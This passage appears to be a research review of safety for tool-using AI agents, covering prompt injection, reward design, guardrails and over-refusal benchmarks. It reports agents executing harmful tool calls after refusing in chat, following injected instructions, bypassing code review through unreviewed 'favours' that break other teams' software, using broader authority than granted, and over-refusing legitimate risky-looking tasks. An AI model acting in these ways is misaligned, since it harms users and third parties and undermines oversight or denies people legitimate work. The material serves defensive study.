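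## Agents that use tools and deal with other agents

An agent that can send emails, move money or edit files can cause harm through its actions as well as its text. It may leak a customer's records through a tool call and then write a polite final reply, so a scorer that reads only the reply will miss the leak.

An acting agent also tends to have several partners at once. Suppose a benign user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A single probability p cannot describe both the user and the email's adversarial sender, so the agent needs a separate belief about whoever wrote each instruction. The agent should write the summary and ignore the email's instruction, which is neither simply helping nor simply refusing.

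### Refusing in text and acting anyway

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out through tool calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request as plain chat, as a task with tools, and as a task with tools and added pressure. They then used fixed rules to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

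The table covers harmful requests without the added pressure. The last two columns count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call when tools were available | Unsafe call with safety reminders in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 3% |
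| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool calls more than twice as often as Llama's. A harmlessness reward for an agent therefore has to take its tool calls into account.

A reward that only penalised unsafe calls would favour an agent that seldom acts. Command R has the lowest rate of unsafe calls partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, although every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

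Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem when they measured an internal signal associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. It prevented them mostly because the model then made no call at all, so making a model more inclined to refuse does not teach it which calls are safe.

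Some of the gap may come from wording, because the tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not. Each test also ended with the model's proposed tool call, without running it.

### Execute, refuse or verify

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, designed a reward based on an agent's tool calls. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* labels both user prompts and tools as benign, malicious or sensitive, and the label determines what earns a reward of 1. A sensitive prompt may be innocent but asks for something risky, such as deleting a directory.

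| Situation | What earns a reward of 1 |
|---|---|
| Benign prompt, with a benign or sensitive tool | A well-formed tool call, made without asking for confirmation |
| Malicious prompt | No tool call, and a reply that a classifier recognises as a refusal |
| Sensitive prompt | Asking the user to confirm, then making the call after a "yes" and not after a "no" |
| Malicious tool output | Warning the user and asking for confirmation, then following the answer |

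Everything else earns 0, as does any output that breaks the required format. The second row includes a classifier because when Sha and colleagues penalised only the marker that opens a tool call, the model could still try to invoke tools without it. This is the reverse of the problem in the chat tests, and it means the reward has to check the text as well as the calls.

This is reward gating with three labels instead of two, and it rewards the agent for guessing the label. Suppose a request has a 45% chance of carrying the benign label, a 40% chance of the malicious one and a 15% chance of the sensitive one. The expected reward is 0.45 for making the call, 0.40 for refusing and 0.15 for asking for confirmation. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by making the call, despite a 40% chance that the user is malicious. Asking has the highest expected reward only when the sensitive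 label is the most likely, so uncertainty about whether its partner is benign gives the agent no incentive to ask.

The first row rewards calling a sensitive tool without confirmation, although Sha and colleagues say elsewhere that such tools need it. As written, the rule checks only that the call is valid in form, not that the agent picked the right tool, supplied the right arguments or finished the task.

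DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model wrote the training data, which consisted of 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs. Sha and colleagues trained some models only on threats from users and others on threats from both users and tools. ASB is a public set of risky agent tasks, and a higher score means the agent responds with fewer direct tool calls. InjecAgent measures how often instructions hidden in tool outputs succeed. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures how accurately the agent calls tools on ordinary tasks, and BFCL-Live is a second part of it.

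| Model and training | ASB (higher is safer) | Ant Group's malicious prompts (higher is safer) | InjecAgent (lower is safer) | BFCL | BFCL-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 15.3 | 0.9 | 36.8 | 95.3 | 75.2 |
| 7B, user threats | 69.9 | 99.2 | 26.7 | 84.3 | 54.7 |
| 7B, user and tool threats | 50.1 | 99.9 | 28.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 31.9 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
| 14B, user threats | 88.8 | 97.3 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 |
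| 14B, user and tool threats | 43.5 | 99.2 | 3.0 | 67.3 | 42.2 |

Both models learned to refuse almost all of Ant Group's own malicious prompts. DeepSeek also generated that test set, so the models may have learned to recognise its style. The jointly trained models did much worse on ASB, scoring 50.1 and 43.5.

Training on user threats alone made the 14B model far more vulnerable to malicious tool outputs, raising its InjecAgent score from 12.4 to 51.4. This may be because the training rewarded the model for acting promptly for benign users but never for being cautious about tool outputs. That explanation is tentative, since the 7B model did not get worse in the same way. Joint training lowered the 14B model's score to 3.0.

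After joint training, the 14B model's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 67.3 on BFCL and from 74.8 to 42.2 on BFCL-Live. Sha and colleagues say that general performance did not degrade significantly, which fits the 7B model's BFCL score but not these results. Scores on their own utility test rose, from 75.0 to 94.6 for the 14B model. Rewarding any well-formed call could produce this pattern by making the agent more likely to use tools without making it more accurate.

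If 1% of 10,000 tasks contained a malicious tool output, then going by these scores, joint training would stop about 9 more attacks and cause about 2,800 more wrong calls. On a harder version of InjecAgent, where the score fell from 43.6 to 1.2, it would stop about 42 more attacks. Joint training is therefore worthwhile only if a successful attack is at least 65 times as bad as a wrong call on the harder version, or about 300 times as bad on the easier one.

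### What a confirmation is worth

During training, the environment, rather than a user, answered the agent's requests for confirmation with a random "yes" or "no". The answers gave no evidence of the user's intent, so the agent could learn only to ask and then obey the answer.

An agent that asks the user to confirm an action and obeys the answer protects users from some attacks but not others. If a tool output tells the agent to transfer money, a benign user who never asked for a transfer can refuse, but a malicious user who wants the transfer will confirm it. If the odds that a user is benign start at 19 to 1, adversarial users always confirm, and benign users confirm 90% of the time because they sometimes notice a mistake, then a "yes" lowers the odds to about 17 to 1. The agent treats that answer as permission, even though it is very weak evidence of bad intent.

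A better simulation would give each user a goal and have the user answer the agent's questions based on that goal. The agent could then learn when an answer resolves the doubt about the user's intent and when to refuse despite the answer.

Asking for confirmation is also useful when nobody is adversarial. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, describe a request to grant delivery access to Alice Smith that doesn't make clear which person the user means. An agent certain that its user is benign could still let in the wrong person. In such cases, the threshold for acting applies to the chance that the action is what the user wants, not the chance that the user is benign.

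Bonagiri and colleagues tested whether agents will stop in such cases. They gave 12 models 144 tasks with benign but incomplete instructions in ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools. Telling the agents to quit when they could not rule out harm raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

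Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Claude's helpfulness barely changed, even though it quit most of its tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues think agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed. The judge may also have given credit for a well-explained stop. Either way, a reward that pays only for completed tasks would train this caution out of the agent.

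### Scoring the legitimate part of a task

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) scores safety and usefulness separately, because a single label for the whole task cannot describe a useful request with an attack inside it. An LLM judge reads everything the agent did and gives a safety score of +1 if all of it was safe and −1 if any of it was unsafe. The usefulness score is +1 if the agent completed every legitimate part of the task and −1 if it did not. If the request has no legitimate part, a safe refusal earns the usefulness +1.

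*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a different reward for agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. The reward is a completion score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a safety score, which becomes 0 as soon as the agent triggers a hazard. The table shows both rewards for a legitimate task that contains an attack.

| What the agent does | AgentSafeEvo's sum | Kang and colleagues' product |
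|---|---|---|
| Completes the task and ignores the attack | 2 | 1 |
| Completes the task and carries out the attack | 0 | 0 |
| Abandons everything safely | 0 | 0 |
| Carries out only the attack | −2 | 0 |

Both rewards favour the right behaviour, but each gives the same score to an agent that writes the summary and leaks a user's passwords as to one that doesn't write the summary. A developer who considers the leak worse must weight safety more heavily in the sum. Weights do not help with the product, since any positive weight times 0 is still 0. Under the product, an agent that sees any chance of finishing safely also does better on average by continuing than by giving up.

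In AgentSafeEvo, Wang and colleagues use a reward that favours more caution when the whole request may be harmful. A wrong decision loses twice as much reward on a harmful request as on a benign one, as in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' self-play with equal weights, so the agent should help only when p, the probability that the request is benign, is above 2/3. But Wang and colleagues use GRPO and normalise the rewards within each task, which again cancels the difference in scale and moves the threshold towards 1/2. They then give more weight to tasks on which the agent's scores vary most, but these weights average 1 across the tasks built from the same starting intent, so they do not restore the difference in scale between benign and harmful intents.

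An attacker model creates the tasks by writing the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' outputs, and it may put the attack in any of them. The defender makes several attempts at each task, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. Both models start from Qwen3-8B and train together.

This reward can favour attacks that the defender cannot learn from. Suppose the defender scores −2 on all four attempts at one task, and on another scores −2 twice and 2 twice. The attacker's reward is 2 for the first task and 0 for the second, but the defender can learn only from the second, where it can compare attempts that worked with attempts that failed. The attacker could also be rewarded for a legitimate task that is impossible to complete. Weighting tasks by the variation in their scores reduces the influence of such tasks on both models, but the attacker's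 reward is still higher for the first task than for the second.

The table compares AgentSafeEvo with Prompt Guard 2, a filter for injected instructions, and with a defender trained against a fixed attacker. AgentDojo measures both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack.

| Method | Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | AgentHarm, harm score | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, user's task completed | BFCL-V3, accuracy |
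|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1% | 50.4 | 22.2% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| With Prompt Guard 2 | 44.1% | 54.7 | 16.4% | 47.4% | 66.0% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0% | 30.0 | 6.7% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| AgentSafeEvo | 17.8% | 6.5 | 6.2% | 66.5% | 66.0% |

On AgentDojo, the filter stopped some attacks but made the agent worse at completing the user's task, while training improved both attack resistance and task completion. Function-calling accuracy hardly changed, unlike that of Ant Group's 14B model. This may be because AgentSafeEvo's usefulness score requires a correct and complete result, not just a valid call. The two projects used different models and versions of BFCL, so the comparison is only suggestive.

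The trained defender is still far from secure. The final attacker succeeded against it 49.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% against the original Qwen3-8B. The main results don't include a score for harmless requests that resemble those in AgentHarm, so over-refusal could explain some of the fall in the harm score. Half of the starting intents in training were adversarial, which may make the agent more suspicious than ordinary use requires.

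Wang and colleagues also take the opposite approach to Ant Group by instructing the defender not to ask the user for confirmation or clarification. The judge fails any result that needs substantial follow-up. The defender can still decline an instruction it suspects, but it must decide from the evidence it already has.

### Learning to continue and learning to stop

Kang and colleagues used their product to describe the behaviour they wanted, not as a reinforcement learning reward. They applied the same standard when choosing examples for the model to imitate. They added hazards such as deceptive pop-ups, fake websites and malicious notes to ordinary computer tasks, while keeping each task solvable. A program checked after every step whether the agent had triggered the hazard, so the agent could not hide it later.

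Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks, 460 of completing a task despite a hazard, and 81 of refusing. OSWorld measures success on ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND gives the agent benign instructions in situations where following them can cause harm. For OS-BLIND, the table shows how often the agent avoided completing the harmful action.

| Training | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
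|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals produced nearly all of the safety gain. The 460 hazard examples added little on OS-BLIND, though they helped the agent stay able to complete ordinary tasks. OS-BLIND gives full credit for refusing or for failing by accident, so the agent may have learned to stop rather than to work around hazards. A reward for safe continuation needs a test that requires both safety and completion, which the product was supposed to provide.

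The final stage used 961 tasks without added hazards and rewarded only completion. It raised OSWorld success by 4.5 points and lowered attack avoidance by 2. The loss is small, but this reward would not prevent a larger one if training continued.

### Using feedback to revise the plan

An agent can also get help with the legitimate part of a task while the agent is running. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIAD, which puts a guardrail model between the agent's plan and its next tool call. The guardrail outputs "proceed", "update" or "refuse", with an explanation. After "update", the agent rewrites its plan to drop the harmful part, and the guardrail checks it again, up to three times.

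Sun and colleagues trained the guardrail by imitation, not reinforcement learning. They collected 5,288 records of agents at work and had GPT-5.4 write the feedback. Tasks that had a legitimate goal but were compromised called for "update", while wholly harmful tasks called for "refuse". They did not train the agents. The table shows averages for four agents on Agent Security Bench, with the attack either in a tool's output or in the user's prompt.

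| Guardrail | Tool output: attack success | Tool output: user's task completed | User's prompt: attack success | User's prompt: user's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 79.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 5.4% | 26.5% | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| The same model after training | 7.8% | 72.7% | 13.0% | 64.5% |

The untrained guardrail stopped more attacks, but often by making the agent refuse. With malicious tool outputs, for every 100 tasks, the trained guardrail let through 2.4 more attacks and the agent completed 46 more of the users' tasks. Training is therefore better unless a successful attack is more than about 19 times as bad as an unfinished task. For attacks in the user's prompt, that threshold is only about 5 times.

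Sun and colleagues tested a guardrail from earlier work that stopped the agent too readily. With Qwen3-32B, only 4.2% of attacks through tool outputs succeeded, but the agent completed only 0.6% of users' tasks. If such a guardrail supplied the harmlessness reward and flagged every task that contained an injected instruction, it would teach the agent to abandon those tasks. The reward should depend on what the agent does with the injected instruction, not on whether the instruction is present.

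TRIAD's feedback slows the agent because the guardrail has to read every plan, and each revision takes even longer. Training the agent on revised plans might remove some of that delay, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Favours between agents

An agent can also cause harm by helping another agent that has no bad intent. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for any change to the other's files. When the reviewer was unavailable, one agent could finish its task only if the other made the change for it. The paper calls such an unreviewed change a favour. The agents shared no reward and had no instruction to help each other.

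Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs on FavorBench, a set of small artificial repositories, and in 95% of runs on tasks from real ones. Some FavorBench tasks were traps, in which the obvious change broke an absent team's software. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours caused such damage, even though a safe alternative always existed. The rate differed greatly between models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused damage in at most 1.4% of its favours.

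A reward that depends on the partner's type would not catch this. The partner is benign, its request is legitimate and the helper has permission to make the edit, so the helper could earn full marks for both helpfulness and harmlessness while doing a harmful favour. The harmlessness score would have to include effects on people outside the conversation. If the developer also wants every such change reviewed, the reward needs a separate penalty for skipping review, because many unreviewed favours do no damage and would not lower the harmlessness score.

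Restricting whom agents could ask for help reduced favours but did not end them. When Choudhury and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna agents to send requests only to the reviewer, the agents stopped asking each other directly, but they still did favours on 61% of tasks, down from 86%. They could see each other's requests in a shared channel and volunteered to help. Telling each agent to edit only what its own task required ended the favours, but it also left the blocked agents unable to finish their tasks.

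Choudhury and colleagues then tried to make the favours safer, in a test where every task was a trap. They either penalised favours that harmed the absent team or reported failures in that team's software after each task. GPT-6-Luna received these scores and messages while it worked, not as rewards during training.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that caused damage | Harmful favours per 100 tasks |
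|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Penalty for damage | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
| Report of failures and edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Report identifying the edit responsible | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

Agents did almost the same number of harmful favours under the penalty as with the more detailed report. But agents given the report did about 69 harmless favours per 100 tasks, compared with about 54 under the penalty. Knowing which edit had caused the damage seems to have helped them find safer ways to help, while the penalty also made them help less often. A training reward could use the same information by penalizing the edit that caused the damage instead of lowering the score for the whole task. None of these measures restored the missing review, and agents that received the reports bypassed it more often than before.

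## Measuring over-refusal against harmful compliance

Most of the experiments so far produce two numbers, one for adversarial partners and one for benign ones. Comparing two agents requires both numbers and some idea of how common adversarial partners are and how bad each kind of error is.

### Four rates and two baselines

Suppose a test has N_A adversarial conversations and N_B benign ones. The agent gives harmful help in H of the adversarial conversations. It safely fulfils the request in G of the benign ones and refuses in R of them.

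| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Defense success rate (DSR) | 1 − H / N_A |
| Harmful-compliance rate | H / N_A |
| Goal completion rate (GCR) | G / N_B |
| Over-refusal rate | R / N_B |

DSR and the harmful-compliance rate always add up to 100%, but GCR and the over-refusal rate often add up to less, because an agent can answer a benign partner and still get the answer wrong. If it succeeds in 90 of 100 benign conversations, refuses in 4 and gives bad answers in 6, its GCR is 90% and its over-refusal rate is 4%. Belaire and colleagues count a benign conversation as complete only if the agent gives correct and safe information, so both mistakes and refusals lower their GCR. Their DSR is also strict, because an agent that tries to help an adversarial partner fails even if its reply is harmless.

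Both rates depend on how long a conversation can last. Suppose an agent produces harmful output on 5% of adversarial turns and helps on half of benign turns. With a limit of five turns, its DSR is 77% and its GCR is 97%. With a limit of ten, the same agent has a DSR of 60% and a GCR of 99.9%. Belaire and colleagues also plot a survival rate, the share of adversarial conversations with no harmful output up to each turn, which doesn't depend on the limit.

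Refusing everyone and helping everyone are baselines for interpreting a score, because neither policy requires judgement. The last two columns of this table give the share of all conversations that each agent handles correctly.

| Agent | DSR | GCR | Correct if half of partners are adversarial | Correct if 1% are adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1% |
| Helps everyone | 0% | 100% | 50% | 99% |
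| Refuses 30% of partners at random | 30% | 70% | 50% | 69.6% |
| Trained agent | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The trained agent does far better than an agent that helps everyone on a balanced test, but helping everyone gets more conversations right when only 1% of partners are adversarial. On WildJailbreak's evaluation set, refusing everything would be correct 90.5% of the time, because 2,000 of the 2,210 prompts are harmful. A paper that reports only overall accuracy, without these baselines, can make a useless agent look good.

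Adding DSR and GCR gives a quick test of whether an agent can tell partners apart at all. In the table, the sum is 100% for an agent that ignores who it is dealing with and 180% for the trained agent. In practice, an agent that tries to help everyone will fail some benign partners through lack of ability, so developers should measure its GCR as a baseline instead of assuming it is 100%.

### How the better agent depends on its partners

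If 1% of partners are adversarial, then 100 of every 10,000 conversations are adversarial and 9,900 are benign. An agent with a DSR of 90% and a GCR of 90% gives harmful help 10 times and fails 990 legitimate requests. Both error rates are 10%, but the agent fails 99 legitimate requests for every harmful compliance.

Suppose one harmful compliance is as bad as c failed legitimate requests. Helping everyone would produce 100 harmful compliances and no failed requests. The 90% agent prevents 90 of those harmful compliances but fails 990 legitimate requests, so it is better than helping everyone if c is above 11. Refusing everyone would prevent the last 10 harmful compliances but fail another 8,910 legitimate requests, so it is better than the 90% agent only if c is above 891. Between those values, the 90% agent is the best of the three.

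A more lenient agent might have a DSR of 70% and a GCR of 98%. Which of the two agents is better depends heavily on the share of adversarial partners. Each cell in the middle columns gives the number of harmful compliances and then the number of failed requests per 10,000 conversations.

| Adversarial partners | Cautious agent (90%, 90%) | Lenient agent (70%, 98%) | Cautious agent is better if c is above |
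|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10, 990 | 30, 198 | 39.6 |
| 10% | 100, 900 | 300, 180 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 500, 500 | 1,500, 100 | 0.4 |

In general, if a is the share of adversarial partners, the cautious agent is better when

c > [(1 − a) / a] · [(GCR of lenient − GCR of cautious) / (DSR of cautious − DSR of lenient)]

A developer who considers a harmful compliance ten times as bad as a failed request should choose the cautious agent if 10% of partners are adversarial and the lenient one if 1% are.

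This calculation needs error rates from realistic conversations. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute because benchmark builders choose difficult prompts. If 2% of benign requests look risky, and the agent refuses 70% of those and no other benign requests, its over-refusal rate in use is 1.4%, or about 139 failed requests among the 9,900 benign partners. Applying the 70% to all of them would give 6,930.

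### Trade-off curves and the trouble with averages

Many agents have a setting that controls how cautious they are, such as the penalty C during training or the score at which a filter blocks a reply. Testing an agent at several settings and plotting DSR against GCR gives a trade-off curve, which runs from refusing everyone to helping everyone. The curve is a straight line between those two ends if the agent cannot tell partners apart, and lies above that line if it can.

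Testing an agent at a single setting gives only one point on its curve. The cautious and lenient agents could be the same model at two settings, in which case neither is better at recognising adversaries. If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, that agent is the better choice whatever the values of a and c. If the curves cross, the choice depends on which part of the curve the developer intends to use.

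The developer should keep choosing more cautious settings only while each point of GCR lost raises DSR by at least (1 − a) / (a · c) points. With 1% adversarial partners and c = 20, that threshold is about 5 points. Moving from the lenient setting to the cautious one raises DSR by 20 points and lowers GCR by 8, which is 2.5 points of DSR gained per point of GCR lost, so the move isn't worthwhile. With c = 50, the threshold falls to about 2 points and the move is worthwhile.

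Averaging DSR and GCR hides all of this. Three agents with scores of 100% and 80%, 90% and 90%, and 80% and 100% all average 90%. Over the same 10,000 conversations, 1% of them with adversarial partners, they would make the following errors.

| DSR | GCR | Harmful compliances | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 1,980 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 990 |
| 80% | 100% | 20 | 0 |

The average also implies a value for c, which depends on the share of adversarial partners. One point of DSR is one conversation here and one point of GCR is 99, so weighting them equally sets c at 99. On a service where half of the partners are adversarial, the same average would set c at 1. The average error that Chen and colleagues used to compare GRPO with GDPO has this problem too, so it is best read alongside the separate rates.

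### How much a small test can show

If an agent refuses about 5% of WildJailbreak's 210 benign test prompts, its true refusal rate on prompts of that kind could be noticeably higher or lower. A common way to calculate the 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. For a rate of 5% on 210 prompts, the interval runs from about 3% to 9%. Across 9,900 similar benign conversations, that range corresponds to roughly 280 to 880 refusals. Four times as many prompts would halve the width of the interval, giving a range of about 3.7% to 6.7%.

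Rare failures are even harder to measure. An agent with no harmful compliance in 100 adversarial conversations could still have a true rate of 3%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations, 1% of them adversarial, would see about 300 cases.

When two agents answer the same prompts, only the prompts that one refuses and the other doesn't help show which agent is more prone to refuse. Suppose one agent refuses 10 of the 210 prompts (4.8%) and another refuses 17 (8.1%), with 5 prompts in common. Then the first agent alone refused 5 prompts, and the second alone refused 12. If the agents were equally prone to refuse, a split at least that uneven would happen about 14% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference between them.

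These formulas also assume that the prompts are independent. Five wordings of one request, as in *OpenSafeIntent*, provide less information than five unrelated requests would. The intervals also don't account for errors in the labels or the judge, and adding more prompts won't fix those errors.

### Benchmarks made of single prompts

XSTest, OR-Bench, WildJailbreak and RedBench provide most of the over-refusal figures in this field. They differ in how their builders obtained prompts that look more or less dangerous than they are.

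XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, all written by hand. One type uses words with two meanings, so a question about killing a computer process sounds violent. Because the prompts are sorted by type, a researcher can see which kinds of wording cause refusals. The set is small, and many current models do well on it because its prompts are short and simple.

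OR-Bench's machine-written prompts are far more numerous, though some are mislabeled. Its hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard, contains about 1,000 prompts that several strong models refused when the benchmark was built. A high refusal rate there is partly a result of that selection, so it is weak evidence of how often a model refuses ordinary users.

For WildJailbreak, researchers collected tactics that people had used against real chatbots and had language models combine them to disguise plain harmful requests. They disguised harmless requests the same way, so the set also includes elaborate role-play prompts that contain no harmful request. This tests whether a model reacts to the disguise or to the request. The set leaves out tactics that became common after the collection.

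RedBench combines existing datasets. Belaire and colleagues used only three parts of it, so a RedBench score means little unless the paper names the parts used. Their version takes its benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, so good results on all three benchmarks are not independent.

All four consist of single prompts. Belaire and colleagues note that multi-turn attacks have no matching datasets, because each message depends on the target's previous reply. They simulated the partner, which adds a source of variation, since a more persistent partner would lower every agent's DSR.

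The benchmarks also measure partial help poorly. XSTest's original scoring has a category for partial refusal, but a single refusal rate does not, so an answer that covers only the safe half of a request may score the same as a flat refusal or full help. Prompts written to be clearly safe or clearly harmful also do not test dual-use requests, which *OpenSafeIntent* was designed to cover.

Finally, none of the four benchmarks involves tools. Gupta and colleagues found that an agent's refusal in text may not carry over to its tool calls. The same may be true of its willingness to do legitimate work.

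### AgentBoundary

Testing an agent on actions raises a new difficulty, because an agent that fails to finish a legitimate task may have been too cautious or not capable enough. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two causes by building four versions of each task. The versions share the same tools, general workflow and subject, but differ in how risky the task looks and whether the action is allowed.

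| | Looks routine | Looks risky |
|---|---|---|
| Action allowed | Easy-benign | Hard-benign |
| Action forbidden | Covert-malicious | Harmful-source |

A language model starts with an openly harmful task. It creates the covert-malicious version by disguising the task as routine work while keeping the harmful step. It creates the easy-benign version by making the smallest change that would make the original safe, such as adding permission or moving the work to a sandbox. It then adds alarming language to that safe version, without changing its actions, to create the hard-benign version. All four versions are checked together using another prompt, and failures are sent back for revision.

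The agent sees the instruction, the tools and the state of a simulated environment, but not which version it has. It may discover some of the facts that determine whether an action is allowed, such as who owns a file or where a message will go, only after it starts work. Two LLM judges then read the full record of its actions and the final state of the environment. One scores helpfulness and the other scores the safety of the tool calls, each from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or more passes.

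Yang and colleagues tested 17 configurations on 1,000 sets of four tasks. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Hard-benign tasks completed | Covert-malicious tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
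| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 completed fewer than three in ten legitimate tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 completed twice as many and was just as safe on the disguised harmful tasks, so GPT-5.5's extra caution did not make it safer in this comparison. SmolLM3-3B did worse than an agent that refuses everything, since its two scores add up to less than 100%.

The headline figures do not fully separate caution from lack of skill. Separating them requires the easy-benign score, because a model that also fails the plain version of a task may just be bad at it. GPT-5.5's utility across all four versions was 65.9%, which could mean an easy-benign score anywhere from about 35% to 100%. The two Qwen models provide better evidence, since the uncensored variant completed 90.2% of hard-benign tasks and the standard one 37.1%. A model of that size can therefore do most of these tasks, and the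 standard model's caution probably explains much of the gap.

The overall utility score is the weaker measure. A safe refusal can count as useful on forbidden tasks, so an agent that refused everything could get about 50% for utility and 100% for safety. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 52.0% for utility and 93.1% for safety. Yang and colleagues do not list an agent that refuses everything among their configurations, though this baseline would have made the utility score easier to interpret.

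The software around a model also changes the result. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of hard-benign tasks in OpenClaw, which pushes the agent to keep using tools until the task is done, compared with 28.1% in OpenAI's Codex. Safety was about the same in both. A refusal rate therefore describes the model and its software together, and quoting it for the model alone can mislead.

Human annotators found the intended contrast between the hard-benign and covert-malicious versions in 98.0% of their checks. The evidence that the automatic judges are accurate is weaker. Their helpfulness scores were within one point of human scores 91.0% of the time, but random scores on a four-point scale would be that close 62.5% of the time, and a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail. Just over half of the 1,000 task sets concern cybercrime, so the results are weighted towards that field.

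Yang and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to correct an agent's reasoning before each action. The model reads the task, the tool names and the record so far, then rewrites the agent's latest thought if it would lead to a needless refusal or a forbidden step. Across ten configurations, the model raised hard-benign completion by an average of 18.2 points and covert-malicious safety by an average of 5.4 points. GuardAgent, a comparison method that generates code to block bad tool calls, made GPT-5.5 slightly safer but cut its hard-benign completion to 18.2%.

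For GPT-5.5, the correction model doubled hard-benign completion to 57.8% and left covert-malicious safety at 99.5%. However, safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so average safety on the other three must have fallen from about 99% to 94%. The totals do not show which of the three accounts for the loss. The correction model may have learned to treat alarming language as a sign of a legitimate task, which would raise completion on hard-benign tasks but reduce safety on openly harmful ones. Most other configurations had no such loss.

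### Using more authority than the task needs

An agent can refuse every adversarial partner and still do something wrong while helping a benign one. For example, it might share a whole folder with a colleague when the user asked it to share one report. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that the usual scores cannot detect this. They define the usual score as 1 if the agent refuses a malicious request or complies with a benign one, and 0 otherwise. Sharing the report and sharing the folder both count as complying with a benign request, so both score 1, however much the folder exposes.

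They propose three separate measures. Competence means that the action does what the user wanted. Restraint means that

auth(a) ⊆ A

where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority that the user granted. Resistance means that the agent is not carrying out a malicious request or an instruction planted by an attacker.

| What the agent does | Usual score | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
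|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the report | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shares the whole folder | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuses | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shares the report, then emails passwords to an attacker because of text inside it | 1 | Yes | No | No |

The problem appears to be common. Li and Zhao cite earlier work in which frontier models, with no attacker involved, used only the authority they needed throughout the task in under 15% of requests. They suggest that this happens because more powerful tools are often easier to call. A tool with narrow powers often requires the agent to specify a folder or an account, while a broad tool needs fewer details.

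They draw from this the much stronger conclusion that training can only teach a model to react to surface features, because the text it reads contains neither the user's grant of authority nor the true source of an instruction. They cite a model that was trained to resist injected instructions but deleted a user account in 78% of attacks presented as quality-assurance testing, while the base model refused. They propose a separate program that keeps a record of the grant, checks every proposed tool call against it, and then allows the call, narrows it or asks a human.

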